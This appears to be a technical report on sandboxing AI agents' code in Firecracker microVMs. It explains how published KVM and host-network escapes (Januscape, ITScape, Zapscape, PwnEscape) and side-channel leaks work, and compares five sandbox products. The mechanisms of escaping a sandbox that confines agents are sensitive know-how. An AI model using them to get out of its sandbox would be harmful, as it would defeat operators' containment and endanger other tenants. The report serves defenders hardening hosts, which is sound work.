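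The bug is in Firecracker's PCI support, which the 2020 version deliberately left out and a later version added as an option. PCI is off by default, and the bug doesn't affect the older method that Firecracker uses instead. Operators can therefore avoid the vulnerability by leaving PCI off, though disk and network traffic may be slower. AWS credits the AI company Anthropic with reporting the bug.

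AWS says neither 2026 vulnerability affected its services. For the jailer bug, it explains that it already restricts access to the directory. Companies that run Firecracker themselves have to set up such restrictions and install each new version.

Firecracker has had five advisories in about seven years, which is few for software this widely used. The small code base probably helps, but the count is a risky measure of how many bugs remain, because fewer people examine a monitor used mainly by cloud companies than examine the Linux kernel. A guest can also attack KVM and the host's network code, whose bugs don't appear in Firecracker's list.

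### Leaks through the processor

Two microVMs on one host can't address each other's memory, but they may share processor caches and other internal hardware. In a *side-channel attack*, a program infers data it can't read by measuring how this shared hardware behaves, usually through small differences in timing.

The best-known examples are the Spectre attacks, public since 2018. A processor often predicts the outcome of a check and continues before the check finishes. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it read stays in the cache. An attacker who can influence the prediction may be able to make another program read a secret and then access a memory location that depends on the secret's value. The attacker can then work out the value by timing reads to see which locations have become faster to access.

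In 2023, Weissman, Eisenbarth and colleagues ran known attacks against microVMs for *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM*. They found that Firecracker, which relies on KVM for its defences against Spectre, added little protection against Spectre or MDS, a group of attacks that leak data from a processor's internal buffers. One variant of an MDS attack threatened programs in microVMs but not ordinary processes on the same machine, and the defences Amazon recommended did not stop it. A Spectre variant still worked with those defences in place and only one thread running on each processor core at a time.

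These were proofs of concept, so an operator can't judge from them how easily someone could steal a real customer's data. Newer processors also have hardware fixes for MDS. The Spectre result is more troubling, because Spectre exploits speculative execution, a basic technique that fast processors still use.

In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack on the monitor process. A program in a guest influences the guesses the processor later makes while running the monitor. On an AMD Zen 4 processor, the researchers used this to read memory from an unmodified QEMU process at about 32 bytes a second, fast enough to extract a disk-encryption key. The weakness affected AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 and Intel's Coffee Lake generation.

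The researchers attacked QEMU, not Firecracker, and a Firecracker process may contain fewer secrets worth stealing. But Firecracker hosts also need the fix, because the weakness is in how the processor separates a guest from any monitor. Linux now clears the processor's record of earlier branches before control returns from a guest to its monitor. Operators get this fix by updating the host kernel.

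Firecracker's guide for production hosts recommends several precautions against such leaks. The main one is to turn off simultaneous multithreading, in which two threads run at once on one processor core and share its caches and buffers. The guide also recommends turning off the merging of identical memory pages, because a guest can use timing to discover that another guest has the same page. Its other recommendations are to avoid swapping memory to disk, to keep the kernel's and processor's defences enabled and up to date, and to use memory that resists Rowhammer, an attack that changes stored bits by repeatedly accessing nearby ones.

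For ordinary isolation, the guide also calls for using the jailer, with a separate user and group ID for each microVM. It warns that a guest can print endlessly to the serial console and fill the host's disk if the operator saves the output without a limit.

Turning off multithreading is expensive. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) describes a new Amazon service that runs container workloads in Firecracker microVMs. On machines with multithreading, customers get half the compute, presumably because the service does not let sandboxes share a core. Agache and colleagues considered all the precautions necessary for a public cloud, but accepted that operators in less demanding environments might skip some. A company that runs only its own agents on a host has less reason to take them all, provided that neither the host nor the neighbouring microVMs hold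 secrets the agents shouldn't see.

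## Januscape: a bug in KVM itself

Firecracker's jailer and seccomp filters restrict the monitor process, so they don't help against an attack that bypasses it. A guest also sends input directly to KVM in the host kernel, and a bug there can affect both Firecracker and QEMU guests. In July 2026, Hyunwoo Kim, who had published Dirty Frag two months earlier, disclosed such a bug, called Januscape.

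### Commands from the monitor

KVM receives input through two interfaces, and an attacker who can use one can't necessarily use the other. The monitor process uses the first, sending ioctl commands through the device file /dev/kvm on the host.

To start a guest with 128 MB of memory, a monitor opens /dev/kvm and sends a command that creates a virtual machine. KVM returns a file descriptor for the new machine, which has no memory or processors yet. The monitor sets aside 128 MB of its own memory, copies the guest kernel into it, and has KVM present that block to the guest as physical memory. Another command creates a virtual processor with its own file descriptor. The monitor then sets the processor's registers and the list of features the guest will see.

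The next command runs the virtual processor. The physical processor switches to the guest while the monitor's thread waits. If the monitor has to handle a VM exit, for instance when the guest notifies its virtual disk, the command returns with the reason for the exit. The monitor handles it and sends the run command again.

A guest can't send these commands, because it has no access to the host's device files. To send them, an attacker has to control either a program on the host that can open /dev/kvm or a running monitor. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31593* appears to describe a flaw in this interface. On hosts using SNP, an AMD feature that protects encrypted guests, trying to update the state of a running encrypted machine could crash the host. Such updates normally come from the monitor.

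### VM exits from the guest

The guest's own interface to KVM is the VM exit. Handling one can involve several large pieces of kernel code.

*Page-table handling* tracks where the guest's memory is on the host. If the guest uses a page that KVM hasn't mapped yet, the processor exits to KVM, which finds host memory for the page and adds an entry to its tables.

*Instruction emulation* covers instructions that the processor can't complete for a guest, such as some writes to device registers. KVM may have to read the instruction from guest memory, decode it and reproduce its effects in software. This code is complicated because the x86 instruction set is large and has many special cases.

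*Interrupt controllers* deliver signals from devices to processors. KVM can emulate them inside the host kernel because involving the monitor in every signal would be slow.

An ordinary program in the guest can cause some exits, for example by using new memory. Root can usually do much more, because it can load a kernel module that edits page tables or writes to the interrupt controller. KVM handles these exits with the host kernel's privileges, so an exploitable bug in that code can give the attacker control of the whole host in one step.

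### Containers that hold /dev/kvm

An ordinary Docker container can't open /dev/kvm. Unprivileged containers lack the permissions to start virtual machines with KVM, while privileged ones may have them, according to *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, an advisory for Ubuntu users (Arnold, 2026). Operators can also pass /dev/kvm to an otherwise unprivileged container, typically because a coding agent needs to run an Android emulator, test an operating-system image or start its own microVMs.

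With access to that device file, the code can use both interfaces. It can send commands as a monitor does, and it can create a guest, load any kernel into it and cause VM exits from there. It also chooses which processor features to expose to the guest. It could use Januscape to become root on the host without ever having been in a virtual machine. Arnold warns of this risk on any host where users can create virtual machines. By default, Ubuntu lets only root and members of the kvm group write to the device, but some other distributions let every user do so.

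An attacker who takes over a Firecracker process, perhaps through a flaw like the one AWS fixed in its PCI support, can also use the ioctl interface directly. But Firecracker's seccomp filters allow only certain ioctl commands, so the attacker can reach less of the interface than code in a container with /dev/kvm can.

### Why nesting brings back old code

Nested virtualization lets a guest run its own virtual machines. The Linux kernel documentation's *Running nested guests with KVM* uses L0 for the physical host, L1 for its guest and L2 for a guest running inside L1. Here, "outer guest" means L1 and "inner guest" means L2.

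In an ordinary virtual machine, each memory address goes through two translations. The guest's page tables translate a program's address into an address in the guest's memory, and KVM's tables translate that into a location in the host's memory. Current processors do both in hardware, with a feature called EPT on Intel and NPT on AMD. Older processors could do only one translation, so KVM merged the two sets of tables into a *shadow page table* and updated it whenever the guest changed its own tables.

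Nesting adds a third translation, but the hardware still does only two. Suppose the outer guest has placed the inner guest's page 5 at page 40 of its own memory, and the host has placed page 40 at page 900. KVM on the host merges these two steps into one shadow entry that maps page 5 to page 900. If the outer guest later moves page 5 to its page 41, KVM has to remove the entry. Because KVM has to merge the steps, nested virtualization makes it use the old shadow code even on hosts with EPT or NPT, as University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw* explains.

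The outer guest controls some of the tables that KVM merges, so root in that guest can feed crafted input to complicated code that rarely runs on a modern host without nesting.

### One missing comparison

KVM reuses shadow tables where it can. It identifies each one by a frame number, which gives the part of guest memory the table covers, and a role, which records what kind of table it is. In one situation, KVM compared only the frame numbers before reusing a table. Root.cz's *Januscape* traces this flaw to an August 2010 change that went into Linux 2.6.36.

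According to the kernel developers' description in Debian's *CVE-2026-53359*, the roles could differ when an entry changed from covering a single 2-megabyte page to pointing to a table of smaller pages. KVM also keeps an index of the shadow entries that refer to each guest page. After reusing the wrong table, KVM could miss some of the index's records when it removed entries, leaving references to freed memory.

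INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53359* (2026) classes the error as a *use-after-free*. The kernel may reuse the freed memory while KVM still holds a reference to it. An attacker who can influence the new contents may then be able to influence what KVM does. If the new contents are not valid for KVM, the host may crash instead. The fix adds one line that makes KVM compare the roles as well.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that in May developers fixed another use-after-free in the same shadow code, CVE-2026-46113. The description of Januscape mentions an earlier fix, apparently the same one, that corrected a mismatch in frame numbers but left the mismatch in roles. Changing a table entry from outside the guest could trigger the earlier flaw, whereas Januscape works from inside. Root.cz reports that it works without any action by QEMU or another monitor.

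### From a crash to control of the host

To exploit Januscape, an attacker needs root in a guest, and the host must offer that guest nested virtualization. Kim's public proof of concept crashes the host, which also stops every other guest on it. He says he also has an unreleased exploit that runs code on the host. Five days after the disclosure, Arnold wrote only that some reports claimed a full exploit existed.

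The best support for Kim's claim is kvmCTF, a contest that Google launched in 2024 because Android and Google Cloud depend on KVM. Participants try to attack the host from a guest on a Google machine, using a KVM vulnerability that isn't yet public. At launch, Google offered $250,000 for a full escape, $100,000 for writing to arbitrary host memory, $50,000 for reading it and $20,000 for crashing the host.

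Kim submitted Januscape to Google for a reward, and Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports that Google paid the top amount, $250,000. A crash alone would have earned far less, so Google presumably saw the full escape work. SecurityWeek's *Linux Kernel Vulnerability Allows VM Escape on Intel and AMD Systems* describes Januscape as the first known KVM exploit that works on both Intel and AMD processors, although the public code has a separate path for each.

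It is less clear how hard the escape is to reproduce, because Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* rates the attack's complexity as high and the official CVE record rates it as low. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* listed no known use of Januscape in real attacks.

The fix entered the main Linux source code on 19 June and reached the stable kernels on 4 July, two days before the disclosure. Many operators still couldn't install it. Cozystack warned in *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) that Talos Linux, a distribution for Kubernetes machines, had no release with the fix. On 11 July, Canonical still listed the fix as pending for all seven Ubuntu releases in its advisory.

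Until they could update, operators could turn off nested virtualization in the host's KVM module. This prevents the attack on Intel and AMD hosts, but the operator has to stop every guest to reload the module. Current kernels allow nesting by default, but Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 left it off, so hosts running that version were exposed only if someone had turned it on.

### Four escapes from June to November

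Januscape was one of three KVM escapes that Kim published in 2026. Other researchers found a fourth.

| Vulnerability | Component | Preconditions | Demonstrated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITScape, CVE-2026-46316 (June) | Virtual interrupt controller on arm64 | ARM host, root in the guest, access to the controller's ITS component | Escape from guest to host |
| Januscape, CVE-2026-53359 (July) | Shadow page tables on x86 | Intel or AMD host, root in the guest, nested virtualization | Public code crashes the host; Kim reports an unreleased exploit that runs code there |
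| Zapscape, CVE-2026-64561 (August) | Shadow page tables on x86 | Kernel privileges in the guest, nested virtualization | Creation of a root-owned file on an emulated host |
| CVE-2026-99312 (November) | Nested virtualization on AMD | AMD host, root in the guest, nested virtualization | Reading about 127 GB of host memory and writing 32 bytes |

ITScape is the only one that doesn't involve nesting. It is a flaw in how KVM handles the ITS, the part of ARM's interrupt controller that directs certain device signals to the right processor. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-46316* explains that simultaneous operations could drop a cached entry's reference more than once, so KVM could free the entry while it was still in use. The attack depends on timing, but MITRE's *CVE-2026-46316* notes that the attacker can create the race from inside the guest and win it. Red Hat lists the primary impact as instability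 or denial of service, which seems too cautious for a flaw with a demonstrated escape. VirtFusion's *ITScape (CVE-2026-46316)* warns that a tenant could run code as root on the host.

Zapscape is another error in the shadow code. KVM removes old shadow tables when it needs room for new ones. Until the fix described in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64561* (2026), KVM checked that the top-level table was valid before this clean-up but not afterwards, so it could add entries to a table that the clean-up had just made invalid. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the exploit can run commands on the host as root.

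Kim demonstrated the complete attack on a machine whose processor QEMU emulated in software. According to a comment in the bug report from Red Hat (2026), he didn't consider it ready for use against a cloud service. Timing and memory layout can differ on a real host, so an attacker might need to do considerable further work. The kernel developers planned a separate fix for a related weakness, in which new tables inherit the invalid status of the table above them.

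The evidence for CVE-2026-99312 is stronger, because the attack ran on a host at DigitalOcean, a commercial cloud provider. Oren Yomtov of Terra Security found the flaw and reported it through DigitalOcean's bug bounty programme. According to TecAdmin, KVM kept using a page table it had already freed when a virtual processor running an inner guest was reset under certain conditions. An attacker who filled the freed memory with false entries could map the host's memory into the guest. The host's memory could include data from other customers' virtual machines.

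The flaw came from an incomplete fix in 2022. Corrected kernels appeared on 17 November 2026, but eight days later Ubuntu was still preparing its packages. TecAdmin found no reports of attacks outside the research. Root.cz also recommends turning off nested virtualization until a fixed kernel is available.

### Whether Firecracker's guests can nest

A guest can use nested virtualization only if the host's KVM module allows it and the monitor includes it in the guest's processor features. For QEMU, the Linux kernel documentation describes one option that passes all the host's processor features to the guest and another that adds virtualization to a named processor model. A contributor to a discussion at Solo5, a project for running small single-purpose guests, suggested that the monitor get KVM's list of supported features and remove those related to nesting.

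Firecracker lets an operator hide processor features from guests with a *CPU template*, usually so that guests see the same processor on different machines. According to a Firecracker release note, the developers fixed two Intel templates, T2 and C3, that had failed to hide the processor's virtualization feature on hosts with Linux 5.10. The note doesn't cover AMD processors or guests without a template. Templates are optional, and the developers had to remove the feature explicitly, so a guest without a template may well receive the feature if the host allows nested virtualization.

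Firecracker's *CPU templates* warns that templates "shall not be used as a security protection", because a guest may still be able to run the instructions of a feature that the template hides. That warning is probably too broad when the hidden feature is virtualization, because a guest has to go through KVM to turn it on, and KVM first checks the feature list that the monitor supplied.

iximiuz Labs, which runs practice machines on Firecracker, gives a more definite answer. Its *Running VMs Inside Playground VMs (Nested Virtualization)* states that Firecracker doesn't expose Intel's or AMD's virtualization features to its guests. iximiuz Labs explains in its newsletter that a guest's kernel can't activate KVM without them. This is good evidence about that service's machines, but not about every Firecracker version and configuration.

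Customers there who need nesting can choose a different monitor, Cloud Hypervisor, which the company says has a slightly larger attack surface. That may be fair for the monitors themselves, but choosing Cloud Hypervisor also lets the guest reach KVM's nested virtualization code, which had at least three serious vulnerabilities in 2026.

An operator who doesn't need nesting should turn it off in the host's KVM module, regardless of the template. Firecracker will still run, because the setting only controls whether its guests can run guests of their own. With nesting off, a standard microVM can't be used to exploit Januscape, Zapscape or CVE-2026-99312. The host should still receive the fixes, since an administrator may turn nesting back on later.

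On ARM hosts, this setting doesn't protect against ITScape. Nanos (2026) argues in *When the bug is real but the path isn't* that a minimal runtime needn't expose the vulnerable path. Firecracker's older way of connecting devices doesn't need an ITS, but PCI devices commonly use one. An ARM microVM's exposure may therefore depend on the Firecracker version and its options, and running a patched host kernel is safer.

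### Firecracker inside a rented virtual machine

These precautions require the operator to control the physical host. Many operators rent virtual machines instead, and Firecracker needs KVM there too. Oracle says that running Firecracker in one of its cloud virtual machines requires nested virtualization, which makes /dev/kvm available inside the machine. On Amazon's EC2, this previously required renting a whole physical server. Classmethod's *[Update] I tried nested virtualization which is now available* describes how Amazon extended nested virtualization to ordinary instances with recent Intel processors in February 2026, and tests it with Firecracker.

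In this arrangement, the cloud provider's machine is the host, the rented machine is the outer guest and each microVM is an inner guest. The published attacks on nesting need root in the rented machine, but the agent's code runs in a microVM. Root there isn't enough, because it doesn't give the agent control of the tables the rented machine uses to assign memory to the microVM. The agent would normally have to escape from Firecracker and become root in the rented machine before it could use a bug such as Januscape to attack the provider's host.

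The operator can turn off nesting in the rented machine's own KVM module, which stops the microVMs from running guests of their own. But nesting has to stay on in the provider's host, or Firecracker won't run on the rented machine. Only the provider can install the fix on that host, and the operator often can't check whether it has.

The operator also has to consider other tenants. A provider that offers nested virtualization to one customer probably offers it to others on the same hardware, and those customers usually have root in their own machines. Arnold warns that another tenant could compromise a customer's machine through a provider's unpatched KVM host. The attacker would then reach the agents' data from outside, however well Firecracker confined the agents.

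Renting a physical server avoids this, because the operator then controls the host kernel and can leave nesting off. It usually costs more and leaves the operator responsible for installing kernel fixes. Ellis's *How to run Firecracker without KVM on cloud VMs* describes PVM, a way to run microVMs on rented machines that lack nested virtualization. PVM uses a modified kernel that relies on KVM's shadow page tables for its guests. This removes the need for nesting in the provider's host, but the rented machine's kernel may then expose similar shadow-table bugs directly to the microVMs.

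## PwnEscape: a bug in the host's networking behind virtio-net

A guest with a network card also sends input to the host's network code, and turning off nested virtualization doesn't limit this. In October 2026, researchers at the security company pwn.ai disclosed a flaw in this code, CVE-2026-99999, which they named PwnEscape. It let a guest read parts of the host's memory and, in the researchers' lab, take over the host.

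### From the guest's queue to the internet

When a guest sends a packet to the internet, its virtio driver puts a small block of metadata, followed by the packet, in the virtual network card's queue and notifies the card. Firecracker's role ends once it writes the metadata and packet to the TAP device, which works like a network card connected to a program.

The TAP driver copies the packet into kernel memory and records its metadata. The host's IPv4 code then checks the packet's header and works out where to send it. Firewall rules may drop the packet, and address translation usually replaces the guest's private address with one of the host's. If the packet is too large for the outgoing link, the kernel splits it into fragments. The physical network card's driver then sends the packet or its fragments.

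The code that runs after the write to the TAP device is ordinary host kernel code, much of which would also run on a Linux router with no virtual machines. KVM only delivers the guest's notification. The host's network code runs with full kernel privileges, so Firecracker's seccomp filters don't restrict it.

Some monitors process packets in an ordinary program instead. Google Project Zero's *thinking outside the box* (2025) describes a flaw in VirtualBox's packet-processing code. A guest could send a packet that overstated its own length and get back a reply containing data from beyond the packet in a VirtualBox process's memory. A similar error in the code behind a TAP device can expose the host kernel's memory.

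### A checksum written over a header

Most packets carry a checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect damaged data. Guests often leave the calculation to the host, which is called *checksum offload*, because the physical card can usually do it faster. The guest's metadata specifies where in the packet the calculation should start and where the result belongs. These values determine where the host kernel will later write in the packet.

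AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026) explains that the host kernel never compared this metadata with the packet's IPv4 header, so a hostile guest could make the kernel write the checksum over a header it had already read and acted on. In the researchers' example, the write changed the header's stated length from 20 bytes to 60. The fragmentation code then copied 60 bytes from a packet that had only 28, so the other 32 bytes came from neighbouring host memory and left the host in the outgoing packet.

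Yibelo's *PwnEscape*, the researchers' own account, points out that a check when the packet arrives can miss the problem. The packet still has its Ethernet header then, which the kernel skips before the IPv4 code starts work. A position that seems far enough into the whole frame to be safe can therefore still be inside the IPv4 header. Copying the guest's values before checking them, as Firecracker must do with its queues, wouldn't help either, because the host kernel does the damage itself and the guest changes nothing after sending the packet.

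AlmaLinux traces the flaw to two changes. In 2008, Linux 2.6.27 added the metadata to TAP devices, and in 2010 developers extended checksum offload to packet sockets, which let a program send packets it has built itself. Docker's default capabilities allow packet sockets, so some containers may also have been able to reach the flaw, although the researchers demonstrated it from virtual machines.

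Hosts use checksum offload all the time, but even heavy use would not reveal the missing check behind PwnEscape, because ordinary guests send correct metadata. In SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*, the security consultant Jacob Krell gives a different explanation for why Januscape went undetected for so long, which is that people rarely used or reviewed the code.

Luo (2025), in *[PATCH net] skb_checksum_help*, had proposed a patch to the same checksum function ten months earlier because the function didn't validate negative offsets. In August 2026, Zhang (2026), in *Linux kernel*, reported a separate bug that let a guest crash the host through a TAP device. An earlier fix had covered one route into the TAP driver but missed another. Zhang's example used vhost-net, a host kernel component that processes the guest's network queue in place of the monitor. Firecracker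 doesn't use vhost-net, but Zhang warned that other programs using TAP devices might be able to trigger the crash.

### Vercel's production service and the researchers' laboratory

Vercel, a web-hosting company, sells a sandbox for code written by agents. Each sandbox is a Firecracker microVM on a physical server rented from Amazon, and the customer's code runs in a container inside that microVM. Vercel treats only the microVM as a security boundary and assumes that hostile code controls the guest kernel.

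Vercel (2026) invited researchers to break this boundary between 18 August and 1 September. It offered up to $50,000 per report from a pool of $1 million and required a live demonstration. Researchers could try to escape to the host or get past the firewall that Vercel runs outside the microVM. According to Yibelo, PwnEscape was the only finding that Vercel rated critical.

The researchers demonstrated the memory leak on Vercel's production service. According to Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel*, each packet a guest sent revealed about 32 bytes, and the guest could repeat the leak for as long as it kept sending packets. Yibelo describes the sandbox as unusually well hardened and says the team found no misconfiguration, so the leak didn't depend on careless settings. Renting physical servers avoids the risks of nested virtualization, but it didn't prevent the leak.

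The researchers obtained root on the host only on their own KVM and Firecracker machines, where they also crashed a host. The first reports did not clearly separate what the researchers had done from what the flaw made possible. The award notice quoted in Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* listed an escape to the host and the ability to read and change other customers' data. It presumably described the flaw's potential effects, because both AlmaLinux and Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* report that the takeover happened in the laboratory. Neither Clubic nor Cybernews found any confirmed attack outside the research.

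Pwn.ai, which sells security testing, says that it found the flaw within three days and spent less than $700 on model use. The three days cover the discovery of the underlying error, not the full escape, and the $700 excludes the researchers' time. The team mainly used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse source code and explore possible attacks, while people chose the questions and directed the work. The team also had previous experience with KVM escapes.

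Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* reports that Adel Ka of the AI company Perplexity claimed to have seen a screenshot of Vercel's award and rediscovered the bug in less than two hours. Ka's AI assistant needed only the hint "VirtIO". Yibelo replied that the search had become much easier once developers were discussing the problem on public mailing lists. As with Dirty Frag, a small public clue may have been enough to undo much of the secrecy before the patch.

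### What the jailer can still protect

In November, Yibelo demonstrated a complete escape from Firecracker 1.16.1 running as root without its jailer. The exploit used its access to host memory to make the Firecracker process run a function the attacker chose. iTnews reports that the function only printed proof that it had run, and that the guest kept working afterwards.

With the jailer, the same function would have run under the monitor's usual restrictions, and this particular exploit would have gained much less. But an attacker who can write anywhere in the host kernel's memory could bypass those restrictions by changing the process's user ID, root directory and seccomp filter, which the kernel stores there, or by taking over a different process that already runs as root.

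How much the jailer helps therefore depends on how freely the attacker can write to kernel memory. In October, the researchers reported writing 64 bytes at selected places. The jailer might still stop an attacker who could reach only a few places. The November exploit suggests that an attacker can write almost anywhere, and getting past the jailer would then take a more elaborate exploit but probably not a second vulnerability. The demonstration ran without the jailer, so it doesn't show how much the jailer would help.

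The jailer doesn't protect against the memory leak or the crash. Firecracker needs its TAP device to send packets, so even a correctly jailed process can pass on harmful packets. A separate network namespace for each microVM doesn't remove the flaw either, because the same kernel code handles packets in every namespace.

### Fix dates, severity scores and AWS's bulletin

Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, announced the finding on 3 October and described it as a KVM flaw, according to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026). The kernel's network developers accepted a fix on 8 October, and it entered the main Linux source code on 14 October. The CVE record, published the next day, placed the flaw in the IPv4 code.

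Gerke lists fixed releases in seven kernel series, from 5.10.272 to 7.2.11. A kernel's version number isn't a reliable way to tell whether a machine has the fix, because distributions often add fixes without moving to the newer version, as ITLDC's *CVE-2026-99999* warns. By the end of October, Amazon Linux, Debian and Proxmox had fixed packages, and Red Hat had them for some products. SUSE and Ubuntu were still preparing theirs.

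The kernel's CVE team scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical. Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE gave it 8.8, or important, because they assumed the attacker needs some privileges in the guest. AlmaLinux reported on 16 October that Red Hat rated it critical, so Red Hat may have lowered its rating. The lower score seems more accurate for an ordinary program, which gives its data to the guest kernel and doesn't normally choose the metadata. The difference hardly matters for sandboxes that give the agent root.

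AWS said in its bulletin of 15 October that the flaw did not affect its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services, and that customers using them did not need to take any action. But Vercel's sandbox also runs on EC2, and a customer who rents a physical server there and runs Firecracker on it also runs the host kernel and has to patch it. AWS listed kernels 4.4 to 6.18 as affected. The flaw is older than 4.4 and the 7.2 series also needed a fix, so the range presumably reflects the versions Amazon maintains.

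### Does leaving a microVM take two bugs?

PwnEscape is a host kernel bug that a guest could exploit without first escaping from Firecracker. It is a counterexample to a common argument for microVMs, which is that an attacker needs at least two bugs to escape one. E2B relied on a version of this argument after Copy Fail, when it said that a program would have to escape from Firecracker before it could exploit a bug in the host kernel.

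In the table, the attacker already has root in the guest and wants root on the host. A program running without root in the guest would usually need another bug to become root there first.

| Location of the first bug | What the attacker controls next | Is a second bug needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Firecracker's emulated devices | The monitor process | Normally yes with the jailer, no if Firecracker runs as root without it |
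| Network code in an ordinary host process | That process | Usually, if the process has few privileges |
| KVM | Host kernel memory | No |
| Host network code behind the TAP device | Host kernel memory | No, if the bug allows sufficiently free writes |

The claim holds best for bugs in the monitor process, such as the one AWS fixed in Firecracker's PCI support. Calif, a security company, reached a similar conclusion about an escape from QEMU on a Mac. Its exploit took over the QEMU process, but macOS confines that process in an application sandbox, so a full escape would have needed a second bug. Calif doubted that the sandbox was very strong but had not broken out of it.

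The claim fails for KVM, as Januscape and CVE-2026-99312 showed, because KVM already has the host kernel's privileges. It also fails for the host's network code, as PwnEscape showed. PwnEscape is harder to avoid in practice, because it doesn't need nested virtualization and most agents need a network connection. A bug in either place may allow only a crash or a small leak, so one bug isn't always enough for a takeover.

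### Narrowing the network path

Operators have to patch the host and restart it, because changes inside the guest can't repair the host's kernel. According to Desde Linux's *PwnEscape*, the fix adds a check in five places where the kernel uses the checksum metadata. The check rejects a packet if the checksum calculation would start inside the IPv4 header. In the CVE record, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-99999* (2026), the kernel developers call this "defence in depth" and say that fuller validation of incoming packets needs more work. Until they finish that work, malformed metadata can still enter the host's network code, and Yibelo expects similar flaws elsewhere in that code.

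A filter can protect a host that can't restart immediately. Clubic reports that the hosting company Hetzner used a temporary defence based on eBPF, which runs small checking programs inside the kernel, while its competitor Netcup began restarting its servers. Ordinary firewall rules are a poor substitute because they mainly check addresses and ports, and a harmful packet can have a permitted destination.

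Such rules still help against other bugs. TecAdmin describes NoisyTCP, a flaw fixed in November that could let anyone who could connect to a listening TCP port crash some Linux servers. An operator can block packets from guests to the host's own ports, which sandboxed code rarely needs to reach.

Disabling checksum offload would remove the metadata that PwnEscape depends on, but only if the host enforces it. Root in the guest can reverse a setting made in the guest or write the metadata directly, so the monitor must clear or reject the metadata before writing to the TAP device. The guest then has to calculate its own checksums and split large transfers into ordinary packets, which uses more processor time. This would barely slow an agent that makes a few web requests, but it might noticeably slow one that downloads large datasets.

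The most complete protection is to give the microVM no network card. An assistant that analyses a spreadsheet can receive the file and return results over vsock, which doesn't use the host's IPv4 code. If the code needs a few web services, a small proxy on the host can accept requests over vsock and make the connections itself. The host kernel then builds the packets, so the guest can't supply their headers or checksum metadata. The proxy adds to the attack surface, but it can run without privileges, and an attacker who took it over would normally still need another bug to control the host.

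## Five sandbox products measured on one host

Most developers get an isolation boundary as part of a product, with settings that someone else chose. In May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured five sandbox products, each with its default settings, on one physical server running Ubuntu 24.04 with Linux 6.8. Three of the products run code in microVMs, each with a different monitor: E2B uses Firecracker, Arrakis uses Cloud Hypervisor, and microsandbox uses libkrun. The other two are gVisor and Daytona, which uses runc containers.

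The comparison assumes an operator who runs untrusted code on their own machines and has no other customers to protect. It leaves out attacks between tenants, side channels and flaws in the software that manages the sandboxes. Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran no exploits, and they gave no overall score because operators care about different risks.

### The main figures

The *engine* is the part of a product that provides the isolation, such as Firecracker or runc. Andronchik and Lokhmakov recorded system calls on the host while each sandbox ran a light or a heavy task 100 times, to see how its engine uses the host kernel. The light task printed text, and the heavy one loaded two of Python's data-analysis libraries. They also read each engine's seccomp filter, ran 28 probes for information about the host, and tried 14 kernel features that past attacks have used.

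| Product and engine | Different host system calls, light / heavy task | Calls the filter allows | Host details leaked, of 28 | Kernel features reached, of 14 | Engine vulnerabilities published in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B, Firecracker | 13 / 13 | 55 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Arrakis, Cloud Hypervisor | 5 / 8 | Not counted, but 32 of 33 threads have a filter | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| microsandbox, libkrun | 22 / 25 | No filter | 0 | 11 | 0 |
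| gVisor | 33 / 41 | 84 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Daytona, runc | 57 / 62 | No filter | 10 | 11 | 4 |

The system-call counts are consistent with the products' designs. Loading the libraries adds no new kinds of call for Firecracker, which only fetches disk blocks, but adds five for Daytona, where the program's own calls reach the host kernel.

The filters protect at different stages of an attack. Firecracker's filter restricts the monitor process, so it matters only after an attacker has taken over that process. gVisor's filter does the same for the Sentry, gVisor's kernel. A container's filter would restrict the model-written program from the start.

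E2B allows few system calls, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that its Firecracker process ran as root on the host, with every capability. Firecracker's jailer normally switches to an unprivileged user, so this installation apparently didn't use the jailer in the usual way. An attacker who took over the Firecracker process would still be restricted by the seccomp filter, but could do much more with the allowed calls than from an unprivileged process. E2B's hosted service may be set up differently.

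The leaks don't let a program escape, but they can help an attacker plan. Daytona revealed the host's kernel version and its processor's microcode revision. Together, these suggest which data-leaking processor flaws the operator has fixed. Daytona also revealed the serial numbers of the host's disks, which permanently identify the machine. gVisor revealed the host's total memory and product name, because the Sentry doesn't yet replace the two files that report them. On a cloud server, the product name often identifies the provider. Arrakis revealed the processor model, which an operator can hide by changing a setting.

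### Daytona's privileged containers

Daytona runs its containers in privileged mode, without Docker's seccomp filter or AppArmor rules, so its row doesn't describe a default Docker container, let alone a hardened one. Andronchik and Lokhmakov acknowledge that Daytona's code causes the problem and that runc works with all the usual protections. But they still call the engine class the dominant security signal for Daytona, which understates the role of privileged mode.

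Some of Daytona's figures probably apply to other containers. A Python program makes much the same system calls with or without a filter, and any runc container uses the host's kernel, so it has the same kernel version. The entry for the filter would change, because a default container has a filter and Daytona's does not.

The number of kernel features reached would change even more. The default profile blocks at least 6 of the 11 features that Daytona's container reached, including io_uring, the keyring and creating user namespaces. A default container might therefore have reached five or fewer, no more than gVisor did. That result would be misleading, since a default container did not stop Copy Fail and gVisor should have. The 14 features don't include the cryptographic sockets that Copy Fail uses.

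Daytona's container also listed 268 device files, whereas an ordinary Docker container has about 15. The probe could open only 4 of the 25 devices it sampled. Andronchik and Lokhmakov attribute the failures to a rule that denies access to devices, but privileged mode normally lifts that rule. More likely, the probe ran as an ordinary user without permission to open the rest. If so, a program running as root in the same container could open more of them.

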